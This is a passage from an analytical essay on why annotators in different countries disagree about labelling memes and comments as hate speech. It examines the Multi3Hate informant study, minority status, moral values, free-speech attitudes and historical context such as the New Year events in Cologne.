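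Annotator identity is a separate category in this list, whereas Sandri and colleagues include it in subjectivity, along with beliefs and background. The separation is useful for comparing countries. Two Indians may disagree about a joke because one has a higher tolerance for rudeness, but that kind of subjectivity doesn't explain why most Indians and most Americans would choose different labels. Xu and Jurgens make a related complaint that coders using the tweet taxonomy infer the annotators' identity from the text, so a tweet on a divisive topic counts as a case of personal bias even if nobody knows what the annotators believe.

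### How far the informants' explanations can be trusted

The informants knew far more about the two societies than a coder who only reads the posts, but there were only seven. If they shared the 97 items equally, each explained about 14, so an informant who tended to mention religion whenever India came up could shift a theme's share by several percentage points.

The informants, who had ties to both countries, were also explaining the votes of other people, the original monocultural annotators. People with ties to both countries are good at noticing what an American would understand and an Indian would not, or the reverse, but they may be worse at judging how strongly someone who has lived in only one of the countries would react. Xu and Jurgens warn against assuming that what is true of a group is true of each of its members, and an informant who explains five Indian votes by what "Indians"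 think makes that assumption.

Asking informants why Americans and Indians labelled a meme differently encourages them to look for a cultural difference. Some of the disputed memes probably need no such explanation, since even randomly formed groups disagreed on 21% of the set, but informants can't tell which ones these are. Researchers could test for this effect by swapping the two countries' labels on some memes, so that informants are told the Americans objected when the Indians did. If informants explained the false results as readily as the true ones, their explanations would be weak evidence about the causes.

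The shares also describe only one of the ten country pairs, the United States and India. The meme about New Year in Cologne was not coded because neither the American nor the Indian majority called it hate speech. A study of Germany and the United States would have included it, probably under historical and political context, and could have found different shares for the themes.

Bui and colleagues report no kappa or other measure of agreement between the author and the hired annotator for the second round of coding, so readers can't judge how clear the codes are. In the two projects that used the tweet taxonomy, trained coders reached only moderate agreement with four main categories and 13 subtypes. Bui and colleagues use 37 codes, which gives coders more ways to differ. Grouping the codes into six themes would remove some disagreements, because two coders can pick different codes within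 the same theme, but it is unclear how many would remain.

Even a high agreement score would not show that the coded reasons are correct. Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators can agree with each other while making the same mistake. Two coders might also correctly file an answer under social norms when the informant had guessed wrong about why the Indian panel objected. Collecting new labels would test the reasons better than more coding. For the invented meme about the nun, researchers could show Indian annotators the same joke with a Hindu figure. If Indians objected mainly because Christians are a minority, fewer of them should call the new version hate speech. If they objected to any joke about faith, the share should stay about the same.

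## Which groups count as vulnerable minorities

One of the memes on which Americans and Indians disagreed is about a brown-skinned person. An informant told Bui and colleagues that Americans could see it as mocking an immigrant or a person of colour, but that Indians would not, because brown people "are not a marginalized group in India".

This explanation assumes that annotators do three things:

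1. They identify whom the meme is about.
2. They judge whether that group is vulnerable in their own society.
3. They read the mockery as an attack if the group is vulnerable, and as a joke if it isn't.

American and Indian annotators may begin to disagree when they identify the person in a captioned picture. An American may see an immigrant, while an Indian sees an ordinary person who looks like most people in the street. They can then label the caption differently even if they agree on what it means.

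The United Nations definition that the annotators read covers attacks on anyone because of their race or colour, whether or not the group is a minority. But people seem to require minority status anyway. Another informant, discussing a different meme, would have voted "non-hate speech" for both countries partly because interviewers "are not a protected minority".

The account of India is also slightly oversimplified. The same study also has a code for colourism, or prejudice based on shades of skin. An Indian annotator could belong to the brown-skinned majority and still object to a joke about someone with darker skin.

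### The groups in the codes

Ten codes fall under this theme. Six concern particular groups: immigrants, women, LGBTQ+ people, Arabs, Indians and Black people. Two more cover class distinctions and racial profiling. The last two cover attacks on a religion as a minority group and groups that are a minority in one country but the majority in the other.

"Minority" is used loosely here. Women are about half the population everywhere, so the code for women's rights must refer to their social standing. The UN definition's open-ended list of grounds does not name class, so annotators must decide for themselves whether a joke about poor people counts as hate speech.

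Christians are the majority in the United States but a small minority in India. This could help explain why most Indian annotators called the "yolo" meme about Jesus hateful and most American annotators did not. But as with the invented meme about the nun, a general rule against joking about faith would explain it equally well.

The dataset also limits which groups could appear. Bui and colleagues searched for memes about immigrants, Hindus, Buddhists, Latinos and gay, lesbian and bisexual people, but dropped these topics because too few picture templates had enough captions. Sensitivity towards immigrants is still one of the codes because people can read memes about Mexicans or brown-skinned people as memes about immigration.

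### Nineteen memes about transgender people

Agreement between countries was lowest in the LGBTQ+ category, at 61% on average. The United States and Germany agreed most in every category.

| Category | Memes | Average agreement | USA and Germany | Lowest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 61 | 78% | 83% | USA and India, 74% |
| Ethnicity | 81 | 77% | 81% | USA and India, 70% |
| Political issues | 44 | 75% | 77% | USA and China, 61% |
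| Nationality | 95 | 69% | 72% | USA and India, 62% |
| LGBTQ+ | 19 | 61% | 73% | USA and China, 42% |

All 19 LGBTQ+ memes are about transgender people, so the category doesn't measure how annotators judge jokes about gay or bisexual people. The American and Chinese majorities chose the same label for eight of the memes and different labels for the other 11, an agreement rate of 42%.

If the 19 memes were a random sample of transgender memes, the 95% confidence interval for American and Chinese agreement would run from about 23% to 64%, entirely below the 74% average for all countries and topics. If the true rate were 74%, the two countries would agree on eight or fewer of the 19 about 0.3% of the time. This probability somewhat overstates the evidence, because 42% is the lowest agreement among ten country pairs, and the lowest of ten results will often look unusual. Allowing for the ten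 pairs raises the probability to at most about 3%.

A bigger problem is that the 19 memes use only three pictures. If Chinese annotators found one of the pictures insulting regardless of the caption, that reaction could change the label on about six memes. The result is decent evidence that American and Chinese annotators disagreed unusually often about these memes, but weak evidence about transgender jokes in general.

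Bui and colleagues think the low agreement reflects "deeper cultural sensitivities and differing norms". This is plausible, but their informants explained only the American and Indian labels, so nobody coded the reasons for the 11 disagreements with China. The agreement rate also doesn't show which country's annotators objected more.

The LGBTQ+ memes also account for little of the total disagreement because there are few of them. On average, two countries disagree on about seven LGBTQ+ memes, compared with about 29 nationality memes.

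### Whom people see as targets

Surveys suggest that people in different countries see different groups as under attack. In UNESCO/Ipsos' *Survey on the impact of online disinformation and hate speech* (2023), about 8,000 internet users in 16 countries each named up to two groups as the main victims of hate speech on social networks in their country. The survey grouped the countries by the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, with the United States in the highest group and India in the lowest.

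| Group named as a main victim | Very high development | Medium or low development |
|---|---|---|
| LGBT+ people | 41% | 26% |
| Ethnic or racial minorities | 41% | 19% |
| Women | 13% | 23% |
| Religious minorities | 13% | 23% |
| The poorest | 13% | 19% |

Ethnic minorities are 28 points ahead of religious minorities in the richer countries and four points behind them in the poorer ones. This fits the informants' view that Americans notice race and Indians notice religion, though each column averages five countries. LGBT+ people rank first or joint first in both columns, so the 15-point gap between richer and poorer countries doesn't mean that people in poorer countries overlook hatred of them.

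The groups a survey lists also affect the answers. The UNESCO/Ipsos list had no entry for migrants. When Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, asked 4,443 adults in February 2026 what hate they had seen online, asylum seekers were the most common target, at 65%, followed by people born abroad, at 61%. *Hate Knows No Boundaries*, a six-country survey, also found that the common targets young people reported varied by country.

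National lists of targets can hide differences within a country, such as those between Singapore's language communities. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* found that Muslims, mainland Chinese and LGBTQ people were the main targets in Singapore's English comments. The association between language and target was modest (a Cramér's V of 0.25, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one).

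People may know that a group is under attack without wanting to protect it, and attitudes to protection can change within a few years. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a research organisation, surveyed people in 33 countries in 2024. In India, Mexico, the United States and some other countries, more people than in 2021 were willing to let the government prevent statements approving of homosexual relationships. Neither this survey nor the UNESCO/Ipsos one included China, so neither can help explain the 42%.

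### Experiments that change the target

If vulnerability matters, people should judge the same insult differently depending on its target. In a 2019 experiment reported in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (2025), Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues showed invented social media posts to 2,622 people in the United States and Germany. Some of the insults and threats, such as "are stupid animals", had identical wording for every group. Respondents judged hateful speech against women and Muslim immigrants more harshly than speech against political partisans.

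The severity of the message mattered more. Only 2% of Americans and 5% of Germans found "Women are just different from men" very or extremely hateful, while 83% and 87% said this of "Women should be killed". In Multi3Hate, annotators from these two countries also agreed more than those from any other pair.

The best evidence that the target does not matter much comes from *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, an experiment with 13,475 people in ten countries. Everyone read a post that called for punishment of "those filthy animals" and was asked what the platform should do. The post was the same except that the researchers randomly varied whether it attacked someone for their ethnicity or skin colour, their gender or their sexual orientation.

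Overall, 74% of respondents wanted the post removed or the account suspended when the post targeted people for their ethnicity, 72% when it targeted sexual orientation and 69% when it targeted gender. Support varied more between countries, from 56% in the United States to 82% in France. The target mattered more among Americans, of whom 48% wanted removal or suspension when it was gender and 60% when it was sexual orientation.

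However, this experiment hardly tests vulnerability. The post attacks someone of a "different" gender or ethnicity from the attacker, so the victim could be a man or a member of the majority. The language is also so extreme that most people would object whoever the victim was. Memes are usually milder, and when the words alone don't make the label clear, annotators' judgements about the target can affect it more.

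When a study names a real minority, other countries may have no equivalent group. In *Harmless Cursing or Hateful Comments*, Weber, Laban and colleagues chose a different stigmatised minority for each country, using Mexicans in the United States, refugees in the Netherlands and Brazilian migrants in Portugal. Portuguese participants rated the attacks as more hateful than Dutch participants did (4.48 against 3.82 out of 5), but the target changed along with the country, and only 304 people took part. Multi3Hate instead keeps the target the same across countries, so a meme about Mexicans concerns a minority in the United States, the majority in Mexico and a group that is almost absent in China.

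Annotators may also be responding to how competent they think a group is, rather than how vulnerable it is. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), people who rated a social group one point higher for competence, on a scale from 1 to 8, gave 3% more hate labels to posts mentioning it. If this pattern holds generally, some of the groups most in need of protection get less of it, because the contempt that makes them vulnerable also makes annotators less likely to label posts about them as hateful.

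### Annotators who belong to the targeted group

Countries also differ in how many of their annotators belong to the groups the memes are about. In Multi3Hate, 14 of the 66 Indian annotators were Muslim, compared with two of the 105 Americans and none of the Germans, Mexicans or Chinese. Sixteen annotators were Black, all of them American. Nobody gave Judaism as their religion, although 18 memes are about it. The published demographics don't show whether any annotators were transgender.

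*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found a mild tendency for people to see hatred of their own group more readily. The tendency was clearer among older people and Mormons but absent in some groups. Political loyalties can have a similar effect. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) describes experiments testing which posts people flag, including one with Americans on both sides of the abortion debate.

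*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared African American and LGBTQ annotators with a control group. Both groups were slightly more likely than the control group to tag comments as attacks on identity. But among comments where the groups disagreed strongly, the control group called more of them toxic.

In a study of eight targeted groups, whether group members or outsiders saw more harm depended on the group. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had 828 people in the United States rate whether a post would be toxic to the group it mentioned. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and outsiders more often chose "toxic". Outsiders saw more harm than members did in posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but less in posts about Asians.

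Identity can't account for the whole 27.5%. Random groups of five disagreed on 21% of the memes in Multi3Hate, and groups of three are less stable, so any two sets of three raters would disagree fairly often. The opposite results for Black and Asian targets are more informative, because chance would not consistently push outsiders in opposite directions for the two groups. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become especially sensitive about some groups, which leads outsiders to overestimate the harm.

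The meme about the brown-skinned person may be a case of this. The American annotators, 83% of whom were white, objected to it, but the Indian annotators, who shared the target's skin colour, did not. Belonging to the targeted group should have made the Indians more sensitive to the meme, while being in the majority should have made them less so. If the informant is right, being in the majority had the stronger effect. Counting how annotators in each country labelled memes about their own people would test this on more than one example.

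### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a targeted group also disagree among themselves, for example about reclaimed slurs, which are insults that some members now use with pride or affection. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected posts containing the n-word, the f-word for gay men or the b-word for women, with 100 posts for each slur. Six to nine people from the relevant community labelled each set.

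The annotators judged each post twice, first imagining that its author belonged to their community and then that the author was an outsider. Each time, they decided whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech. Their two answers often differed. Memes on a public caption site seldom show who made them, so annotators in Multi3Hate may have labelled the same joke differently because they pictured different people making it.

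Even when annotators assumed that the author belonged to the community, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.17 for the n-word and the f-word and 0.20 for the b-word. National panels in Multi3Hate reached 0.39 to 0.47, though their members had far less in common. The comparison isn't quite fair, because posts full of slurs are harder to judge and the annotators had no training. When annotators assumed that an outsider wrote the n-word posts, alpha fell to −0.06, but this figure may be misleading, because if nearly everyone wants such posts reported, a few dissenting votes are enough to bring alpha down to zero.

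The annotators were also a narrow group, recruited through organisations for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and Chance and colleagues don't claim that the annotators represent their communities. People with such similar education and work might agree more than the wider community does. Yet these annotators agreed very little, which is a reason to doubt that a handful of members can provide the group's view, and this matters in deciding whose label should count.

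Some of the differences came from where people grew up. Of seven annotators interviewed, one raised in Nigeria recalled hearing the f-word and other slurs more often than the n-word. Others said that the b-word is used more openly to keep women in their place in several countries outside the United States, while American women and queer people also use it casually. Annotators also noted that the f-word can mean a cigarette in Britain and Australia.

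The communities are also divided internally. One transgender interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging to gay men. Recruiting LGBTQ+ annotators for the 19 memes in Multi3Hate would therefore not guarantee an insider's view of a joke about transgender people, since most of the annotators might not be transgender.

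## Social norms and moral values

Annotators can also disagree about a meme that has nothing to do with minorities. One informant in Bui and colleagues' study attributed such a disagreement to differences in how much authority fathers have. The informant wrote that American parents must follow society's rules on how to treat their children, but in India "the father is the patriarch and can discipline the kids", so the meme insults him.

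The comment makes the most sense if most Indian annotators called the meme hate speech and most Americans did not. Suppose the caption mocks a father for punishing his son. People who expect fathers to discipline their children will see a man ridiculed for doing his duty, while people who expect parents to answer to society will see criticism of a man who went too far. Annotators in both countries can understand the joke and still disagree about whether the father deserves it.

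The United Nations definition has an open-ended list of grounds, which leaves annotators to decide whether being a father counts. An annotator who thinks the caption demeans all fathers could reasonably say that it does. Another might think the caption attacks only what one man did but still choose "hate speech" because it is offensive, and the two votes would look the same in the data.

A short definition of hate speech seems to do little to keep annotators' personal norms out of their labels. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave three groups of annotators the same 200 tweets. Annotators who read a short definition agreed with each other no more often than those who reported their personal feeling. Only detailed guidelines raised agreement, from about 73% to 94%.

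### Nudity, diet, police and religion

Social norms are the largest theme, with 16 of the 38 codes. Besides family structure, these codes cover politeness, transport, poverty, hard labour, war, guns, sexual violence and democracy. Bui and colleagues don't report how often each code occurred, so the codes show which norms the informants mentioned but not which mattered most.

Two codes concern nudity. Nudity alone cannot make a meme hateful under the UN definition, because a naked body does not attack anyone. But if people in a country consider public nudity shameful, showing someone undressed can humiliate them. An annotator there may see contempt for the person's group, while one from a country more relaxed about nudity may see only a silly picture.

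Norms about diet can also lead annotators to disagree. Many Hindus do not eat beef, so a caption about serving a Hindu a hamburger may look like an insult to the faith to annotators in India and like a joke about fussy eating to annotators in the United States.

Multi3Hate has 23 memes about law enforcement, and no topic has more. The UN definition leaves out communication about state officials, so a joke mocking the police counts as hate speech only if it also attacks a protected group. Many jokes about the police also involve the people officers stop. An annotator who trusts the police may take such a joke to be about a criminal, while one who thinks officers mistreat Black people may see it as racist.

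On religion, survey data support the informants' view that Americans tolerate a lot. Pew Research Center's *The boundaries of free speech and a free press* (2015) reports that people in most countries support free speech in general but are less willing to allow speech that offends minorities or religious groups. Americans were unusually permissive about both, with 77% willing to allow public statements that offend religion and 67% willing to allow those that offend minorities. This fits the split between Americans and Indians over the "yolo" meme about Jesus.

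### The same comments in 21 countries

The informants compared only two countries, and nobody measured the moral values of the people whose votes they were explaining. For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, and gave them a questionnaire about their moral values after they had rated a set of comments. The same team describes the data in *D3CODE* (2024).

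The 4,554 comments were all in English and came from two collections by Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation tools. The team chose half because earlier annotators had tended to disagree about them. Another 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the last 10% expressed a moral sentiment.

Each participant rated 35 of these comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", along with five harmless ones as an attention check. At least three people from every region rated each comment. Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, but regional differences remained with or without it.

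Average scores were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13). They were lowest, at 0.80, in both Oceania and the Sinosphere, the team's term for China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. Averages below 1 imply that the five-point scale runs from 0 to 4.

The scores differed significantly in 25 of the 28 possible pairs of the eight regions. They did not differ significantly between North America and Western Europe, between Oceania and the Sinosphere, or between sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian region, which also includes Singapore. The regional differences persisted when the team controlled for age, gender or social status.

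With about 150,000 ratings, though, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The Arab countries and Latin America are one of the 25 pairs that differ significantly, although their averages are only 0.06 points apart. The widest gap between any two regions, 0.39 points, is about a tenth of the scale. Differences between individuals were much larger than differences between regions or countries.

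Regional averages can also hide differences between countries. If everyone rated the same number of comments, participants in Mexico must have averaged below 1, because those in Brazil and Argentina both averaged above 1.2 and the average for Latin America was 1.13. The Sinosphere's low score comes mainly from China, where the average was below 0.6. Under the same assumption, the rest of the Sinosphere would average about 0.9 or more, which is higher than Oceania's average.

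### How moral values affect the ratings

The questionnaire is based on Moral Foundations Theory, according to which people everywhere share several kinds of moral concern, called foundations, but weigh them differently. The questionnaire's 36 statements produce a score from 1 to 5 for each of six foundations. In the table, a higher F-statistic means that regions differed more on a foundation, relative to the variation among people in the same region.

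| Foundation | Concern | Difference between regions (F) | Significant mediator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding physical or emotional harm to others | 34 | Yes |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | 13 | No |
| Proportionality | Rewards in line with merit or contribution | 51 | No |
| Authority | Deference to legitimate authority and tradition | 102 | No |
| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's own group and competing with others | 158 | No |
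| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination | 204 | Yes |

A mediation test estimates how much of the difference between regions is due to a third factor, in this case a moral value. Suppose people in one region rate comments 0.30 points higher than people in another, and also score half a point higher on Care. If each extra point of Care goes with a rating 0.14 points higher, Care accounts for 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.07 of the 0.30 points, and the other 0.23 must have different causes.

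Davani and colleagues found significant mediation effects only for Care (0.034 points) and Purity (0.007 points). These are absolute values, because the signs depend on how the regions are coded. Even the Care effect is less than a tenth of the widest gap between regions.

A value can differ greatly between regions without explaining much of the difference in their ratings. The informant's account of the patriarchal father concerns authority. The F-statistic for regional differences was three times as large for Authority as for Care, but Authority was not a significant mediator. The informant may still be right, because the team did not select comments about fathers or families. Deference to authority may strongly affect how people rate a particular meme even if it has very little effect on their ratings of the average comment.

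The team also split each person's Care score into their country's average and their own distance from it. People one point above their country's average rated comments 0.14 points higher. Ratings were 0.27 points higher in countries where the average was one point higher, but this result was not statistically significant (p = 0.087). For Purity, both figures were 0.05, and again only the individual one was significant.

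Davani and colleagues conclude that individuals' values affect the ratings more than national values do. The results for Care don't establish this. The national estimate is nearly twice the individual one, but it is much less precise because it is based on 21 countries rather than 4,309 people. The true national effect could be zero or larger than the individual effect.

The link between Care and offensiveness might also partly reflect how people use rating scales. Someone who tends to choose high numbers will seem both more caring and more easily offended. *D3CODE* identifies a group of participants who scored high on all six foundations, most of them from the Indian region, sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries. But if a tendency to choose high numbers explained the whole link, the other four foundations should have been mediators too.

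### Hofstede's cultural dimensions

Davani and colleagues also compared the ratings with six national scores developed by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist. Comments received higher offensiveness ratings in countries with higher scores for these four traits:

- **Uncertainty avoidance**, or discomfort with ambiguity (coefficient 3.83).
- **Individualism**, as opposed to putting the group first (4.80).
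- **Femininity**, Hofstede's term for valuing cooperation and modesty over competition (2.73).
- **Short-term orientation**, or attention to the past and present more than the future (8.57).

Power distance (the acceptance of unequal power) and indulgence (the freedom to satisfy one's desires) had no significant association with the ratings. A dislike of ambiguity could plausibly make people object to comments that others would let pass. The result for individualism is harder to explain, because the United States and Australia are among the most individualist countries on Hofstede's scale but belong to regions with low offensiveness ratings. With only 21 countries and six dimensions, a few unusual countries could produce this result.

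People in countries more culturally similar to the United States tended to find comments less offensive, but the association was not significant (p = 0.18). Excluding China made the association stronger and significant (p = 0.005), which shows how much one country can affect the result.

### Are some countries simply stricter?

A single strictness score for each country would explain much of the disagreement if people in some countries objected more to everything. India and the United States fit this pattern. In the 21-country study, Indian participants averaged above 1.2, while North America was one of the more lenient regions. In Multi3Hate, the Indian majority also called more memes hateful than the American majority did.

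China doesn't fit. It had the lowest offensiveness scores in the 21-country study but the highest hate share in Multi3Hate, at 63%.

| | 21-country study | Multi3Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese participants | 176 | 70 |
| Question | How offensive is this? | Is this hate speech? |
| Material | English comments | Memes with Mandarin captions |
| Age | 14% aged 18 to 30, 19% aged 50 or over | 61% under 30, 3% aged 50 or over |
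| Recruitment | Residents of China fluent in English | Native Mandarin speakers, some perhaps living abroad |

Annotators' answers may depend on whether the task asks them to rate offensiveness or identify hate speech. People may find a joke about a nationality only mildly offensive but still think it meets the definition of hate speech. If Chinese participants also reserved the top of the five-point scale for extreme cases, their average would be low even if they objected to many comments. A yes-or-no vote would not show this habit.

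Insults may feel weaker in a second language, which would lower the scores for English comments. But language alone can't explain the Chinese result, because most participants in Egypt and Brazil were presumably also reading a second language, and their scores were among the highest.

**Topics.** Multi3Hate has 21 memes about China and 20 about Asians. If the Chinese majority had called all 41 hateful and matched the American rate of 51% on the rest, it would have called about 58% of all the memes hateful. Memes about the Chinese annotators' own group could thus explain at most seven of the 12 percentage points between the two countries. The comments in the 21-country study were more often about gender, sexuality and religion. Chinese annotators may be more lenient on some of these subjects, as they were on the two feminism memes.

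Davani and colleagues suggest that the low Chinese scores may be due to an unusual sample, in which two-thirds of the annotators were between 30 and 50. The Chinese annotators in Multi3Hate were much younger. If young people in China take offence more easily than older people, both results could be right, but neither study tests this.

About 60% of the Chinese annotators recruited for Multi3Hate had a master's degree or doctorate, compared with 17% of the Americans. If many of the Chinese annotators were studying or working abroad, they may have experienced being a minority, which could make them more sensitive to jokes about nationality and race.

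The two studies differ in all five ways, so their results can't show which difference matters most. Asking one group of Chinese annotators to judge the same items with both questions, in English and in Mandarin, would separate the effects of task and language from those of age and recruitment.

The order of regions from strictest to most lenient also changes from one comment to the next. The majority in Oceania, one of the two most lenient regions, rated as offensive a comment accusing Trump supporters of defending a "child predator". The majority in the Arab countries, which had the highest average score, did not. A strictness score for each region would have predicted the opposite. Chance may have contributed, because *D3CODE* lists this comment among those that divided regions most, and a region's majority can rest on only three people.

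### Which content people take most seriously

People in two countries can be equally strict but worry about different things. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) studied these priorities among 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam.

The researchers described 66 types of harmful content, such as a post calling people from a certain country insects, and showed each participant half of them. Participants said how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers capped extreme answers and converted each person's amounts to the same range, which removed differences in currency and in general strictness. They then averaged the two amounts to get a severity score.

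Some differences resemble the informants' codes. On a scale from 1 (most severe) to 66 (least severe), sexual content had a median rank of 21.5 in Egypt, 32 in the United States and 43.5 in Vietnam. Violence had a median rank of 23 in the United States and 46 in the Philippines. Sexually explicit language and selling marijuana each ranked 43 places higher in one country than in another.

People in all eight countries had broadly similar priorities, ranking child exploitation near the top and clickbait at or near the bottom. Correlations between national rankings ranged from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines, with 0.75 for the United States and India. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless emphasise that no two countries had the same ranking and that countries disagreed more than they agreed.

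Differences in rank can also exaggerate differences in opinion. Severity rose exponentially with rank in every country, but a ten-place gap corresponded to a difference in severity of about 34% in the United States and only 16% in India. With roughly 100 people rating each type of content in each country, chance could easily move an item several places, especially in India.

How much harm people perceive may also depend on how safe they feel. In a study described in the University of Michigan's *More harm perceived globally regarding online harassment*, people outside the United States generally saw more harm in online harassment than Americans did. Those who had little trust in other people or felt unsafe in their neighbourhood also tended to see more harm. An annotator who expects threats to lead to violence may therefore judge a hostile post more severely than someone with the same moral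 values who lives in a safer place.

### Support for free speech

Bui and colleagues also have a code for views on free speech. Annotators who find a meme nasty may still choose "non-hate speech" if the "hate speech" label seems like a call for censorship. Annotators who care less about free speech have less reason to avoid that label.

Most people support free speech in principle. In a 35-country Pew Research Center survey, a median of 59% considered it very important that people can say what they want without government censorship. Pew's *Free Expression Seen as Important Globally, but Not Everyone Thinks Their Country* (2025) says that interviewers reached Germans by phone but spoke to Indians and Mexicans in person, which may have affected how openly people answered.

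The Future of Free Speech asked more specific questions in its 2024 survey. Its index combines eight questions, including whether people should be free to make statements that offend minorities or the respondent's own religion. The Future of Free Speech (2025) gives scores for three of the Multi3Hate countries, and the organization also gives India's rank.

| Country | Free speech index | Rank out of 33 | Memes called hate speech in Multi3Hate |
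|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80.7 | 9 | 51% |
| Mexico | 76.0 | 13 | 55% |
| Germany | 74.8 | 15 | 59% |
| India | Below 73.4 | 24 | 60% |

Across the four countries, the more a country supports free speech, the fewer memes its annotators called hateful. This would be expected if attitudes to free speech affect labels, but four countries would fall in this exact order by chance one time in 24. Mexico and Germany are also only about one point apart on the free speech index.

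Attitudes within a country can differ more than these national scores do. The Conversation reports that 47% of Americans aged 18 to 34 would allow speech that offends minority groups, compared with 70% of those over 55. American support for free speech is also falling. According to a news report by Angele Latham, the United States fell from third in the 2021 ranking to ninth in 2024.

In Multi3Hate, only 30% of the American panel was under 30, compared with 61% to 76% of the other panels. If younger Americans are quicker than older ones to call a meme hate speech, an American panel as young as India's would have labelled more memes hateful than the 51% this panel did, and the gap between the two countries would have been smaller.

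Politics could have a similar effect. The Future of Free Speech's *Who cares about free speech* (2021) found that people on the right were more willing to accept statements offensive to minorities, particularly in Western countries. In Multi3Hate, 19% of the American annotators called themselves conservative or moderately conservative, compared with 14% of the Germans. The German panel was also younger. Age and politics could therefore both have contributed to its higher share of hate labels, even if Germans and Americans of the same age and politics would have chosen the same labels.

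## Historical memory and stereotypes

One of the South African posts in CREHate reads "Wow. Rainbow turned completely black". Lee and colleagues report that South Africa was the only one of the five countries where most annotators called it hate speech. South Africans have called their country the "rainbow nation" since the end of apartheid, so they can read the post as a complaint that Black people have taken over. Readers who don't know the phrase may see only an odd remark about colours.

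Both sides in the dispute about the patriarchal father could understand the joke and still disagree about whether it was acceptable, but some annotators may not have noticed anything to object to in the rainbow post. Two of the six themes cover disagreements that depend on what the viewer already knows: historical and political context, and stereotypes unknown in one country.

The historical and stereotype themes together account for 31% of the coded disagreements between the United States and India. The stereotype theme has one code, and the historical theme has nine: conflicts between Hindus and Muslims, communal violence, colonialism, colourism, communism, anti-Semitism, discrimination against Latinos, the history of Germans, and political tensions. Indians are likely to know more about conflicts between Hindus and Muslims, and Americans more about discrimination against Latinos, so either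 panel can misunderstand a text.

### Not knowing an event and judging it differently

Different national histories can also divide annotators who know the same facts. One informant told Bui and colleagues that because of the Cold War, Americans find it much more acceptable to "decry Chinese communism as completely evil", and that this legacy did not affect India. The comment implies that most American annotators did not label the meme hateful, while most Indian annotators did. Both panels presumably knew that China has a communist government, but the informant's point is that Americans have heard such attacks for decades and no longer find them shocking.

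The explanation is plausible but incomplete. India fought a border war with China in 1962, so Indians have their own reasons to dislike the Chinese government. Americans may also have seen the meme as an attack on a political system, which the United Nations definition does not protect, while Indians may have seen it as an attack on Chinese people.

An interviewer could find out whether an annotator lacked knowledge or judged the meme differently by asking questions in a fixed order:

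1. The annotator labels the meme without any help.
2. The interviewer asks what the meme refers to and whom it mocks, without mentioning the event.
3. The interviewer gives a short, neutral account of the event that does not discuss the meme.
4. The annotator labels the meme again and explains the choice.

Annotators who can't name the event in step 2 and change their label in step 4 probably lacked knowledge of it. Those who describe the event correctly in step 2 but still choose "non-hate speech" have judged it differently. Some will learn about the event in step 3 and keep their label, so they lacked the knowledge, but having it earlier would not have changed the result.

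Telling people about an event also hints that it matters, which alone could make them more likely to choose "hate speech", so a second group should read an equally long text about something irrelevant. Suppose 20% of Americans and 75% of Germans initially call a meme hateful. Of the Americans who then read about the event, 50% call the meme hateful, compared with 25% of those who read the irrelevant text. The information then accounts for 25 points of the original 55-point gap. The other 30 points come from differences in judgement, or from knowledge that a short text can't supply, such as the memory of having lived through the event.

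Bui and colleagues' informants could not separate the two causes in this way. An informant may know that Americans rarely hear about violence between Hindus and Muslims without knowing whether the five Americans who judged a particular meme had heard of it.

### New Year in Cologne

The meme with the caption "just in time for new year in cologne" seems to be a clear case of missing knowledge. To find it hateful, a viewer has to make several connections:

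1. New Year in Cologne means the night of 31 December 2015, when hundreds of people reported sexual offences.
2. The public argument that followed was about refugees.
3. "Just in time" suggests that whoever is in the picture is coming to do the same.
4. The joke therefore presents a whole group as sexual attackers because of where they come from.

Someone who has never heard of that night can't make the first connection. Someone who knows about the crimes but not the argument over refugees may see a tasteless joke about sexual violence that targets no protected group. Germans who make all four connections can still disagree about the last one, for example if some think the meme mocks people who blame refugees for everything.

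About 64% of the German annotators were in their twenties, so if they labelled the memes in 2024, they were between about 11 and 21 on the night of the events. Many of them probably know it mainly from the years of debate that followed. All the German annotators were white and none was Muslim, so the objection probably came from people outside the group under attack.

Bui and colleagues explain the background to the meme in a footnote, but they did not ask the German annotators why they called it hateful or check whether annotators elsewhere had heard of the events. Other explanations also fit the label. Annotators in one country often disagree with those in the other four, and some of these cases will be due to chance. The events in Cologne are still the most convincing explanation, because the caption names the city and the night.

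The way Bui and colleagues selected memes may have excluded others like this one. To find memes that are hateful only when the words and picture are combined, they gave the captions and written descriptions of the pictures to Llama 3, a language model from Meta. If the model failed to connect a caption with a local event, the annotators may never have seen the meme. Historical context could therefore account for more disagreement among ordinary memes than it does in this set.

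### Local politics in English posts

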